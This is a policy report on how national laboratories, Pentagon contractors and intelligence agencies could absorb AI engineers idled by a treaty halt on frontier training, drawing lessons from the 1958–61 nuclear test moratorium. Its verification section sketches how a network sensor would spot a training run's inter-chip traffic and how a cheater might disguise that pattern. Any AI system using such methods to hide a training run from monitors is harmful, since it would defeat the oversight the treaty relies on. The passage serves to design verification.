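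The work would be familiar to a cluster engineer. The team had to adapt software to run on Aurora's Intel chips and find the causes of unstable training runs. It also cut a data-preparation step from an hour to two minutes, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT*. The team has trained one model on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and hopes to build others with 400 billion parameters or more.

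Outsiders have also used Aurora. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Intel team in India trained a family of models called Mula on it. Most of these are "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The largest uses 10 billion of its 220 billion parameters at a time. The team stopped training it after 100 billion tokens because it only wanted to show that the method worked.

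The table gives the estimated size of each run. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters in use by the number of tokens, then by six.

| Model | Parameters in use | Tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the 10^24 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Mula model | 10 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10^21 | 0.6% |
| Mula-7B | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | 3% |
| AuroraGPT, 7 billion parameters | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^22 | 8% |
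| AuroraGPT, planned 400 billion | 400 billion | 2 trillion | 5 × 10^24 | 480% |

The third row assumes that Argonne's finished model is the 7-billion-parameter one, which seems likely but isn't certain. The last row is a model that Argonne has planned but may never build. It would be about the size of DeepSeek-R1.

The department is developing its biggest model so far, Genesis-Science-1, with Arcee AI, an American developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The company describes the model as "trillion-parameter-class" and says it has secured the computing power and will do the training. Government scientists choose the problems, supply data and test the results. The model could easily exceed the limit, because a model that uses 30 billion parameters at a time would do so if trained on 6 trillion tokens.

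This division of labor affects which idled engineers the laboratories could absorb. On its website for the project, the Department of Energy asks contributors for practice tasks for reinforcement learning (RL), scoring rubrics and experts who can review a model's work. An engineer who builds RL environments could do that at a laboratory. A pretraining researcher would probably find the job she wants at Arcee instead, but a halt would end that job.

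### How many newcomers they could take

ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, puts the department's scientists, engineers and technical staff at about 40,000, ten times the number of idled engineers (4,000). But most of them are physicists, chemists, nuclear engineers and technicians whose jobs an AI engineer couldn't fill.

Hiring conditions also vary between laboratories. The weapons laboratories are busy. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (October 2026) describes NNSA's workload as its largest since the Cold War, although the administration has cut the federal staff who oversee it. Several civilian laboratories have been shrinking. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, lost at least 114 people in May 2025 and another 134 in February 2026, according to CPR News' *National Lab of the Rockies, formerly NREL, lays off more than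 130* (2026). Together, these losses equal about 7 percent of its late-2024 staff.

Other cuts were small. Brookhaven, on Long Island, laid off about 20 people in July 2026, partly because its main collider had closed, and kept about 2,950 (MacGowan, 2026, *Brookhaven National Laboratory lays off about 20 workers*). The contractor at Idaho dismissed some staff, probably fewer than 50. None of these layoffs targeted AI staff, but they show that working for a contractor does not protect employees when the department's priorities change.

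The laboratories don't usually publish how many people they lose to AI companies or how many machine-learning specialists they hire, so any estimate of how many idled engineers they could take on involves some guesswork. The estimate below assumes that they replace everyone who leaves and that a small share of those openings would suit an idled engineer.

| Case | Technical staff who leave each year | Openings that suit AI engineers | Newcomers from turnover | Newcomers from new money | Total in the first year |
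|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 5% | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Middle | 6% | 10% | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| High | 8% | 15% | 480 | 610 | about 1,100 |

In the high case, Congress grants the full $1.2 billion it refused this year. That is $732 million more than the Senate draft, although the two figures cover slightly different programs. If a third of the difference went to new staff, at $400,000 each for salary, benefits and overhead, it would pay for about 610 people. This would be a one-time addition, because the same level of funding the next year would go to paying the same people.

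In the middle case the laboratories would need nearly 17 years to hire 4,000 people, about as long as the 2023 talent surge would have needed. In the high case they could hire nearly 1,600 in two years, or 40 percent of the total. That would be a significant contribution, but Congress would have to pay for it during whatever crisis had caused the halt.

The newcomers would also face competition. In October the department announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship, according to Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*. The department also wants to help prepare 100,000 Americans for science and technology careers over ten years, and some of them will apply for the same jobs.

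### What they could work on

The table sorts the laboratories' likely AI work by the terms of the draft treaty. Another agreement could draw the lines differently.

| Work | Under a halt | Idled staff who would fit best |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating reactors, materials and rivers | Legal | Cluster engineers |
| Running existing models for scientists | Legal | Cluster engineers |
| Small models for one scientific field | Probably legal | Pretraining and data staff |
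| Testing existing models | Probably legal | Builders of RL environments |
| Technology for verifying the halt | Legal and badly needed | Pretraining researchers, cluster engineers |
| Better training methods for general-purpose models | Illegal or monitored | Pretraining researchers |
| Training above 10^24 operations | Illegal | Whole teams |

The laboratories have a lot of work that idled AI engineers could legally do. The Department of Energy set out 26 challenges for Genesis in February 2026, and ten concern nuclear power, nuclear cleanup or the weapons complex. Many call for a digital twin, which is a detailed computer model of a real machine, or a surrogate model, which is trained to imitate a slow simulation and gives a rough answer much faster. An engineer might train a surrogate on thousands of simulated reactor designs, use it to pick out the best few, and run the full simulation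 only on those. Such a model needs far less computing power than a chatbot and is useful only within its field.

Argonne also runs a service that gives its researchers access to about 30 existing models. By September 2025 it had handled more than 8.7 million requests. Such a service needs staff to keep it fast and secure. A halt would make the service more valuable, because scientists would be using the same models for years.

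Testing could also occupy many people. In February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories spent a day trying models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems. Thakur reports that they produced over 2,800 problems and more than 15,000 graded answers. These are useful for learning what existing models can do, but without new frontier models, demand for such tests would eventually fall.

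### Verification research

Verifying the halt would suit pretraining researchers best. The weapons laboratories have long experience with nuclear verification, and Los Alamos has trained international nuclear inspectors for decades. For an AI halt, inspectors would need ways to tell what a data center is doing without learning its owner's secrets.

They could start with the traffic between chips. During an ordinary training run, thousands of chips work on one model and exchange updates every few seconds. When a company serves a finished model to customers, small groups of chips handle separate requests and exchange little data with other groups. A network sensor could check for the training pattern and send inspectors only a yes or no. The inspectors would also need seals that show whether anyone had opened a server or bypassed the sensor.

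A cheater would try to disguise the pattern, for example by having the chips exchange updates less often. Someone has to find out whether that would work, and engineers who have spent years speeding up giant training runs are the best people to do it. At a laboratory, they could build a detector, try to fool it with a small model, and improve it.

This research teaches the engineers how to hide a training run. A government could reduce the danger by inviting scientists from the other parties to join the work, so that everyone learns the same methods. It would then have to do the research at a site those scientists could visit, and most of Los Alamos is closed to them.

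### The same people and machines

The laboratories couldn't easily separate legal from illegal work by assigning different staff and computers to each. Argonne's ModCon project, which supplies AI tools for Genesis, covers both reasoning models and safety tests, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission*. The project's staff help decide how to train and evaluate models.

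Much of the engineering in AI training and scientific simulation is identical. Vooturi and colleagues wrote software that used Aurora's chips more efficiently and trained one model 1.71 times as fast. Under the draft treaty, that could count as restricted research. But an engineer who makes a fluid simulation run faster does very similar work. She finds out which chips are waiting for data, rearranges the calculation and measures the result. Her employer couldn't forbid her to think about how the lesson applies to a language model.

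Aurora is a good example on the hardware side because Argonne bought it mainly for science. When the Intel team spread its largest model over 12,288 processors, about a tenth of the machine, each processor still ran at around 90 percent of its efficiency in a much smaller run. A government that wanted to cheat could use a supercomputer that already had a legitimate reason to run day and night, instead of building a new data center that would raise suspicion.

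### Open offices and closed ones

Other governments could keep track of idled staff at Argonne or Oak Ridge fairly easily, because researchers there publish papers, give talks and share computers with outside scientists. Argonne belongs to a consortium on large models with more than 80 members, including institutes in Japan, Germany and Spain. Foreign colleagues would notice if several well-known members stopped publishing at once. Something similar happened in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Allies were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to tell him.

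The weapons laboratories would be much harder to inspect. Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia also do open research, but their sites have large classified areas that foreign inspectors would find very hard to enter. Chinese and Russian inspectors would need waivers just to get past the public areas. El Capitan is in one of the classified areas and runs simulations of nuclear weapons. It has more than ten times as many chips as Lux, and although they are older, it could probably exceed the draft treaty's limit in less time. No American government is likely to let a Chinese official look through El Capitan's job logs.

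An engineer at Livermore with a clearance could also move from open to secret work without changing employers, and her neighbors would see no change in her daily commute.

The government could answer part of this objection by sending pretraining researchers only to the open laboratories and publishing their names and projects. This would rule out some of the best-funded posts, because the weapons laboratories are busier. Other governments could also check that it was keeping this promise only while the researchers stayed at those laboratories.

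## How the Pentagon and intelligence agencies obtain frontier AI

Staff at the national laboratories train small language models. The military departments and intelligence services seem to buy frontier models from companies, and the people who train those models stay at the companies. A pretraining researcher would therefore find few jobs at these agencies that use her main skill. But if her company has a defense contract, she could do government work without changing employers.

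### The classified-network agreements

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with several AI companies to put their products on its classified networks. Oracle joined later that day, bringing the total to eight, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and the start-up Reflection develop large general-purpose models. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle matter more here as cloud providers. Nvidia is best known for chips, but its agreement covers its Nemotron models, according to a source quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*.

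The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which hold information classified up to Secret, and Impact Level 7 networks, which hold Top Secret and other highly sensitive material. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reported that it was unclear which companies already had permission to operate on them. A Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times that some companies had active contracts and others had not yet signed formal ones. The department didn't disclose what it was paying.

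The Pentagon also runs GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models for unclassified work. More than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The department has apparently trained none of the main models on the platform.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the deals were a way to avoid relying on a single supplier. Of the platform's original partners, only Anthropic had models in classified use, and the department had fallen out with the company. Michael sought more suppliers, including developers of open-weight models, instead of proposing a government training team, which would have been slower and much more expensive.

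Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy, issued that January, also assumes a steady supply of commercial models and sets a goal of deploying new ones within 30 days of public release. The strategy calls for more computing power and seven "Pace-Setting Projects," according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Serving existing models to more than a million people takes a lot of chips, so the call for more computing power doesn't imply that the Pentagon wants to train models.

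A training halt would end the supply of new models. The Pentagon and other militaries could keep using the models they had, but an official who wanted a better model than a rival's could no longer buy one. Military demand for people who can train models is low now partly because companies do the training, so that demand could rise once training became illegal.

### Who does the work under such a contract

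OpenAI has published more about its arrangement than most of the others. It explains in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon can reach its models only through the cloud and cannot install them on devices such as drones. OpenAI runs the safety system itself, including programs called classifiers that check for forbidden uses. Engineers with security clearances work alongside government staff, and safety researchers with clearances help monitor and improve the system.

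Suppose a military analyst asks the model to summarize reports about a weapons shipment and it refuses. An engineer with a clearance can check the request to see whether the model or a classifier blocked it. If a classifier blocked it, she may be able to fix the classifier herself. If the model needs more training, she would have to describe the problem to colleagues without clearances, perhaps by making up a similar request about a harmless shipment. They would retrain the model on ordinary company computers and send back a new version.

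Most of the jobs would suit only some of the idled staff.

| Work | Likely employer | Idled staff who would fit best |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping models running on a classified cloud | Company | Cluster engineers |
| Updating classifiers and investigating refusals | Company | Safety and fine-tuning staff |
| Connecting models to military records | Company or government | Builders of RL environments |
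| Testing models and approving them for use | Government | Evaluation staff |
| Training the next frontier model | Company | Pretraining researchers, until a halt |

Agencies also need people to buy the models and teach staff to use them. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser, told DefenseScoop that users need training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. She thinks much of the benefit will come from ordinary office work, such as filling out forms and formatting talking points. The Pentagon can support these uses without hiring engineers who have led model pretraining.

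The companies haven't disclosed how many people work on these agreements. If each of the eight needed 25 to 100 people with clearances, the total would be 200 to 800, but that range is a guess. The cloud providers presumably already employed many of these people, since they have served classified customers for years.

Open-weight models could create a few jobs closer to training, because the government can retrain them on its own data without asking the developer. For example, it could make a model better at reading maintenance manuals. A handful of fine-tuning specialists could do this work for several agencies.

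### What the intelligence agencies do themselves

Most information about AI at the National Security Agency (NSA), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and Britain's GCHQ is classified, including the size of their AI teams. They could be training large models in secret, but their public disclosures suggest that they mostly use models built by others.

The NSA, which intercepts communications and protects government systems, set up an AI Security Center in 2023. The center helps defense contractors and AI developers protect their systems from theft and tampering. In October 2024 President Biden also directed it to test, in classified settings, whether new models could help with cyberattacks. Both tasks require people who understand how frontier models work, but neither requires the NSA to build one. The center's staff size is not public.

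The CIA has built Osiris, a tool that summarizes public and commercially available information for analysts across the intelligence agencies. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press in 2024 that Osiris used models from several commercial providers, which he wouldn't name. He also declined to say whether the agency was using generative AI for anything important on its classified networks. That year, Microsoft provided intelligence agencies with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection.

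GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, is relevant because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Parliament's intelligence committee has put GCHQ's total staff at roughly 7,000. The agency is a partner in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which Britain announced in November 2024 with £8.22 million of initial government funding. That would pay for a few dozen researchers for a couple of years but is far too little for a frontier training run.

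This is fairly good evidence about the agencies' everyday tools but poor evidence about their secret research. The NSA has decades of experience with very large computers. Its data center in Utah was reportedly built for about 65 megawatts, enough to power tens of thousands of modern AI chips, though the agency doesn't disclose what it keeps there. Outsiders therefore can't rule out a large training run by assuming that the NSA lacks a suitable building.

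The agencies have been getting smaller. In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that the administration planned to shrink the CIA by about 1,200 people over several years, partly by hiring less. The NSA reportedly planned to cut up to 2,000 civilians that year. In August the director of national intelligence announced she would cut her office by nearly half. Because the CIA and NSA don't publish their headcounts, it is hard to tell how large the cuts were by late 2026 or whether they affected AI teams.

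Some people who leave US intelligence go to AI companies, which are hiring them to protect against foreign spies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The companies would still have valuable models to protect during a halt, so they would compete with the agencies for the same security specialists.

Defense intelligence agencies such as the NSA would also need a separate deal to use OpenAI's models, because the company announced in March 2026 that its Pentagon agreement did not cover them. The 200 to 800 jobs above therefore don't include supporting those agencies, and that work could add some more jobs.

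### Anthropic's exclusion

An engineer at Anthropic would have a harder time moving into Pentagon work through her employer. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began early the next year, when the company insisted on keeping limits on the government's use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

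In March 2026 the government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The label lets officials keep a supplier's products out of government contracts, and they normally use it against companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court and got opposite results.

A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on August 27, and a permanent injunction blocks its designation as a supply chain risk. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. The judge found that the designation didn't meet that standard and was "unlawful retaliation," as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

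The second designation is still in force. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it 2–1 on September 25, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. The majority concluded that the Pentagon didn't have to show malicious intent, and that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that this contradicts the California judge's finding of retaliation.

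Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not announced a decision by November 20. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

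For now, the Pentagon can order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their work for the department. Contractors don't have to do so until a contracting officer tells them in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The order covers the company's products and services, so it wouldn't stop an Anthropic engineer from joining the Pentagon or another contractor.

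The appeals court's reasoning could also affect whether the Pentagon wants its own staff to train models. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model after handing it over, but the majority still accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit what the military did with it. A defense official who takes that seriously has a reason to want a government-trained model, and would need people who can train one.

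### Whether AI staff would take the work

Many AI engineers dislike military work, though nobody knows how many would still refuse it during a halt. In late April 2026, hundreds of Google employees urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to keep the company's AI off classified systems. They worried about "inhumane or extremely harmful" uses and argued that secrecy could keep them from finding out about these. Google was among the companies in the Pentagon's announcement the same week.

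Google employees had more success in 2018, when several thousand protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. The smaller number in 2026 may mean that opposition has faded, or that employees are more afraid of losing their jobs. The hundreds who signed are also a tiny share of Google's roughly 190,000 employees, most of whom have nothing to do with frontier training.

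Surveys give a better idea of opinion, but the most relevant ones are old. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers. About 58 percent strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 percent for military surveillance and 6 percent for logistics. The following year, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed AI professionals at American companies and found that most felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Both surveys predate ChatGPT and the Anthropic dispute, and neither focused on people who train frontier models.

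The large differences between tasks are probably still useful, since an engineer who would never work on targeting might happily fix software that orders spare parts. On a classified network, she would have less control over what her work supported and might not learn how people were using her software. OpenAI tried to reassure its staff and the public by ruling out domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, though some users and employees will trust those promises more than others.

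Other technologists have sought military work. The Navy received about 300 applications for ten places in a new part-time program, the Navy Innovation Unit, after advertising it on social media. Ben Kohlmann, the assistant secretary in charge of personnel, said there was "a lot of desire amongst the American public to serve," but conceded that the Navy had "limited financial levers" compared with companies (Harper, 2026, *Navy’s new innovation unit seen as key pipeline*).

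The 300 applicants are weak evidence about frontier AI staff, because the program is meant for founders and chief executives, offers a senior rank and lets people keep their regular jobs. Many of the applicants may have known little about AI. Still, the number shows that a small program can find enough volunteers even when AI companies are paying very high salaries.

A company can't assign an engineer to classified work without her knowledge, because she must agree to a background check before she can get a clearance. But it can sell the military a model she trained before the halt, even if she objects.

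A halt could make AI engineers more or less willing to do defense work. Some would take a defense job because they needed the money. Others would suspect that a government hiring pretraining researchers planned to cheat, and anyone who supported the halt would have a strong reason to refuse. A secret program would therefore disproportionately attract people who thought the halt was a mistake. Even if 80 percent of the roughly 4,000 frontier staff at American companies refused all military work, about 800 would remain.

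### New organizations and part-time officers

Several new military and intelligence bodies have "AI" or "autonomous" in their descriptions, but none has announced jobs for people who train frontier models.

| Organization | Announced | Known size |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Warfare Command | September 2026 | No staffing figure |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | Four named officials |
| Army's Detachment 201 | June 2025 | 7 part-time officers |
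| Navy Innovation Unit | June 2026 | 25 part-time officers planned |

Hegseth wants the Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its planners aim to have an initial version by October 1, 2027, and to send President Trump their choice of commander by January 7. They also need new legal powers from Congress, though they think Hegseth can delegate some existing powers if Congress doesn't act in time.

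The command will want people who know robotics and can get cheap drones into service quickly. RL specialists could be useful because developers often train robots in simulation before testing them outside. A model that steers a small drone has to run on a small chip, so training it would probably take far less computing power than the draft treaty allows. Drone work may be the best legal match for RL specialists' skills in the military, but it is also the weapons work the surveyed researchers disliked most.

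The Super Intelligence Force is a coordinating committee. Trump announced it on October 4, 2026, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and will not be a research laboratory. The other officials named in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* are Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Michael from the Pentagon, and Kupor from OPM. Since Kupor oversees Tech Force, the group could recommend more AI hiring, but it has few jobs of its own.

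Detachment 201 puts senior technology executives into the Army Reserve, where they advise generals part time while keeping their civilian jobs. It began with four members in June 2025, and the Army added three more a year later (Sampson, 2026, *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit*). Of the members, Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, probably has the most relevant experience training frontier models. The first group worked on munitions supply data, factory investments and drone strategy.

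The Army also wants technologists with less seniority as full officers. Those with three to five years of experience can now join operational units as lieutenants or captains, although they still have to learn land navigation and marksmanship. The Army has shortened the process from more than 18 months to about six. It normally brings in fewer than 50 officers a year this way across all fields, including medicine and law, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers*. Even if it took ten times that number and they were all idled engineers, it would need eight years to take 4,000 people.

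The biggest shortage is in cybersecurity. Mark Gorak, a Pentagon official responsible for this workforce, said in November that it was 24,000 people short, out of about 240,000. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* that the department plans to test candidates on practical tasks and give less weight to credentials. That would help idled engineers who have never held a security job.

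There are six times as many of those gaps as there are idled Americans (4,000), but some are probably military posts or lack funding, and many require experience in defending networks. A cluster engineer could learn the work fairly quickly, while a pretraining researcher would be starting again in a new field at a much lower salary. However, another government would have less reason to worry about her in that job.

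### Moving without changing employer

The easiest way into defense work would often be through the engineer's current employer. Suppose the OpenAI researcher from the pay example loses her pretraining job. OpenAI could move her to its Pentagon contract, sponsor her clearance and give her unclassified work until it is granted. She would stay on OpenAI's payroll, and her stock could keep vesting.

The federal pay ceiling and the law against outside pay wouldn't apply to an OpenAI engineer working on a government contract. If the contract reimbursed OpenAI's costs, the government would cover only part of a very high salary, as it does at the national laboratories. OpenAI could pay the rest itself or sell its services at a fixed price instead.

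She would still have to wait for the clearance, and the company generally couldn't move her noncitizen colleagues to classified work with her.

The contract also has to be big enough to cover the engineer's pay. Excluding Anthropic's, the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI developers were worth up to $600 million in total. Spent entirely on staff, that would pay about 1,700 people a $350,000 salary for one year, or about 320 people at $1.85 million each, which includes the average stock grant at OpenAI. Much of the money presumably goes to computing and software, so the real numbers would be considerably lower.

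Defense revenue is growing, and OpenAI is preparing for more of it. In November 2026 the company hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army secretary two months earlier, to advise on national security. It had already put Paul Nakasone, the former head of the NSA, on its board and partnered with Anduril, a defense company, to help detect drones. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, said the company was trying to strengthen its relationship and its business with government agencies (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*).

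This would be an efficient way for a government that meant to honor a halt to employ people. The government wouldn't have to create posts or set up new offices, and companies would decide which engineers suited the work. The companies might also keep together teams that agencies would have to break up.

The same arrangement would worry other governments more than ordinary federal hiring would, because the move wouldn't appear in federal employment records and her company would still have the chips for a large training run. The Google employees who signed the April letter feared they wouldn't know what their own company was doing on classified networks, and a foreign inspector would know even less than they would.

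## Weapons laboratories during nuclear test halts

Governments have kept specialists employed through a halt before. The United States kept its weapons laboratories open when it stopped testing nuclear weapons from 1958 to 1961, and again when it stopped in 1992. Laboratory staff found legal work close to testing, and preparing to resume tests became an official aim. The first halt ended in under three years, but the current one has lasted 34. A halt can therefore last while weapons scientists stay employed, though employing them can make it harder to trust.

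### How the 1958 moratorium began

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend US tests for a year from October 31 while diplomats negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in November and then stopped too. Both sides relied on public promises, without a treaty or inspectors.

Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that designed American weapons, hurried to test before the deadline. According to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), they set off 37 devices in Nevada in seven weeks and had another hanging in the air, unfired, when time ran out. A company that knew a training halt was coming would have a similar reason to start its biggest run early. Ogle was a physicist who had worked on the tests since 1945, and four colleagues finished his book after he died. The history is very detailed, but its editors firmly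 believed that the country needed to test.

Eisenhower didn't want to break up the laboratories. On the day he announced the halt, he wrote to their directors that weapons development had to continue with no less urgency than before. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that owned the laboratories, told them to be ready to resume tests with minimal delay. Some people had argued that the world would believe in a ban only if the government dissolved the laboratories, but according to Ogle, nobody took this very seriously.

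### What the scientists did without tests

Before the halt, officials wondered whether good people would stay to work on weapons they could never test. Willard Libby, the AEC's acting chairman, expected that analyzing the latest test data would keep the laboratories' staff busy for 18 months to two years. He also wanted every weapons scientist to spend some time on basic research to keep the laboratories "young and scientifically agile."

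Ogle describes what happened to several groups at Los Alamos:

| Specialty | Work during the halt | Effect on testing skills |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing radioactive debris | Old samples, foreign tests, reactors for nuclear rockets | Stayed in practice |
| Measuring neutrons | Rocket reactors, plans for future experiments | Stayed in practice |
| Measuring how fast the chain reaction grows | Half moved to rocket reactors, half became advisers | In serious jeopardy for some time |
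| Detailed measurements inside hydrogen bombs | Studying old records | Very poor morale by the end |
| Blast and light from explosions | Sensors for detecting other countries' tests | Stayed in practice |

Livermore had more work that resembled testing. Its director, Edward Teller, promoted Plowshare, a program to use nuclear explosions for peaceful projects such as digging a harbor in Alaska. McCone had told the laboratories that the moratorium didn't cover Plowshare, so Livermore could keep designers and test crews busy planning for it. He also admitted that any competent weapons scientist could tell from the instruments around an explosion whether it was really a weapons test. Livermore set off no Plowshare explosions before the moratorium ended, but the planning kept some of its people together.

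The armed forces had less work of this kind, and they lost far more people. According to Ogle, the Air Force's Special Weapons Center shrank from about 1,000 staff in 1958 to 14 in 1961. He thinks the worst single loss was a planning office of about 60 military staff, which disappeared in the summer of 1959. The office had found out what each group of experimenters needed and arranged their equipment and transport. The scientists remained, but nobody was left to coordinate their plans. A frontier training team could lose its abilities in the same way if its members all found good jobs in different agencies.

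Time's *The Atom* reported that frustrated weapons specialists began drifting into other fields. *Reflections of a Nuclear Weaponeer* (Shelton, 1992) shows how easily someone could return. Shelton resigned from the Defense Department during the moratorium, studied the effects of nuclear weapons at an aircraft company, and came back as a contractor when the Soviets resumed testing.

### The secret hydronuclear experiments

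Some Los Alamos staff did work that was much closer to a weapons test. A typical warhead of the time contained plutonium or enriched uranium surrounded by high explosive, which had to squeeze the metal evenly from all sides to set off the warhead. If an accident sets off the explosive at a single point, the weapon should not produce a significant nuclear explosion. Designers call this one-point safety, and in 1958 they could confirm it only with a nuclear test.

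In June 1959 two Los Alamos designers went back over old test data and concluded that several weapons might not be one-point safe, as Thorn and Westervelt describe in *Hydronuclear Experiments* (1987). Four weapon systems that had entered service the year before were suddenly in doubt. The laboratory couldn't redesign them without tests, so it proposed a series of much smaller experiments:

1. Build a version of the weapon with far too little plutonium or uranium for a nuclear explosion, and set off the explosive at one point.
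2. Measure whether a chain reaction starts to grow.
3. Add slightly more material and repeat, staying below an agreed limit on the energy released.
4. Use the results to work out what the complete weapon would do in an accident.

McCone assured Eisenhower that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive, and Eisenhower approved the plan. The message that reached Los Alamos at the end of December described the work as "not a nuclear weapon test." That same week, Eisenhower told the public that the country would continue "laboratory-type experiments" during the moratorium. Few listeners would have known that these involved exploding bomb parts underground in New Mexico.

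Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments in 1960 and 1961, and Livermore carried out fewer in Nevada. Most of the energy releases at Los Alamos were tiny, and the largest equaled four-tenths of a pound of explosive. Hardly anyone outside the laboratory knew about the program until Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, mentioned it in a 1976 memoir.

The experiments showed that one weapon was dangerous, and the laboratory replaced its design with a safer one that it had already tested. In 1966 a B-52 crashed near Palomares, Spain, and the explosive in one of its bombs went off, scattering plutonium but causing no nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that without the change, a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times as likely.

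Los Alamos also used the method to gather data on how plutonium and uranium behave under pressure. The data improved the safety calculations, but they are also useful general knowledge for a weapons designer. An AI laboratory could face the same ambiguity during a training halt. A researcher might train a small model to study a safety problem and learn something that would help her train a bigger one.

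### Who decided what counted as a test

The laboratories had argued about very small tests before the moratorium started. Teller thought that any test too small for other countries to detect should be legal, and suggested allowing explosions of at least 100 tons. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, disagreed. According to Ogle, he told the AEC in October 1958 that a safety test with any nuclear yield would violate the spirit of the moratorium. Los Alamos began doing such tests fifteen months later.

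Bradbury insisted that the President understand exactly what he was approving. But the laboratory wrote the proposal, the agency that owned the laboratory recommended it, and nobody consulted the Soviet government. Most officials with a legitimate safety problem and a plausible reading of the rules would probably do the same.

The limit rose in the late 1970s, while President Carter was negotiating a complete test ban with Britain and the Soviet Union. After a long internal fight, his officials decided that the ban should allow experiments with yields of up to 100 pounds, 250 times the yield of the largest Los Alamos experiment. Thorn and Westervelt write that the laboratories' experience during the moratorium drove much of this debate, although most of the participants didn't know about that experience.

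### How ready the United States was in 1961

The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, and carried out 45 tests in 65 days, including a test of the largest bomb ever exploded. A program of that size must have taken months to prepare, and the Soviets kept the preparations secret while their diplomats were still negotiating.

The United States tested a weapon underground two weeks later, but most of the construction and support crews had gone, and the country didn't test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. High-altitude tests over the Pacific went badly. One of them, Bluegill, took four attempts over nearly five months. Ogle's editors blame the trouble in the Pacific on the failure to keep the necessary people and equipment together. They may be right, but some of the delays came from missiles and tracking equipment that could easily have failed anyway.

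The editors also think the United States would have been less ready if the Soviets had resumed testing a year or more earlier. By 1961 Livermore had bought equipment for Plowshare, and the laboratories had reassembled some of their test crews. The editors call this fortuitous and give little credit to contingency planning. On this account, scientists kept their skills mainly by doing related work that the government wanted for other reasons. Pretraining researchers could likewise keep their skills during a training halt if laboratories hired them to build scientific models, even if nobody planned to resume frontier training.

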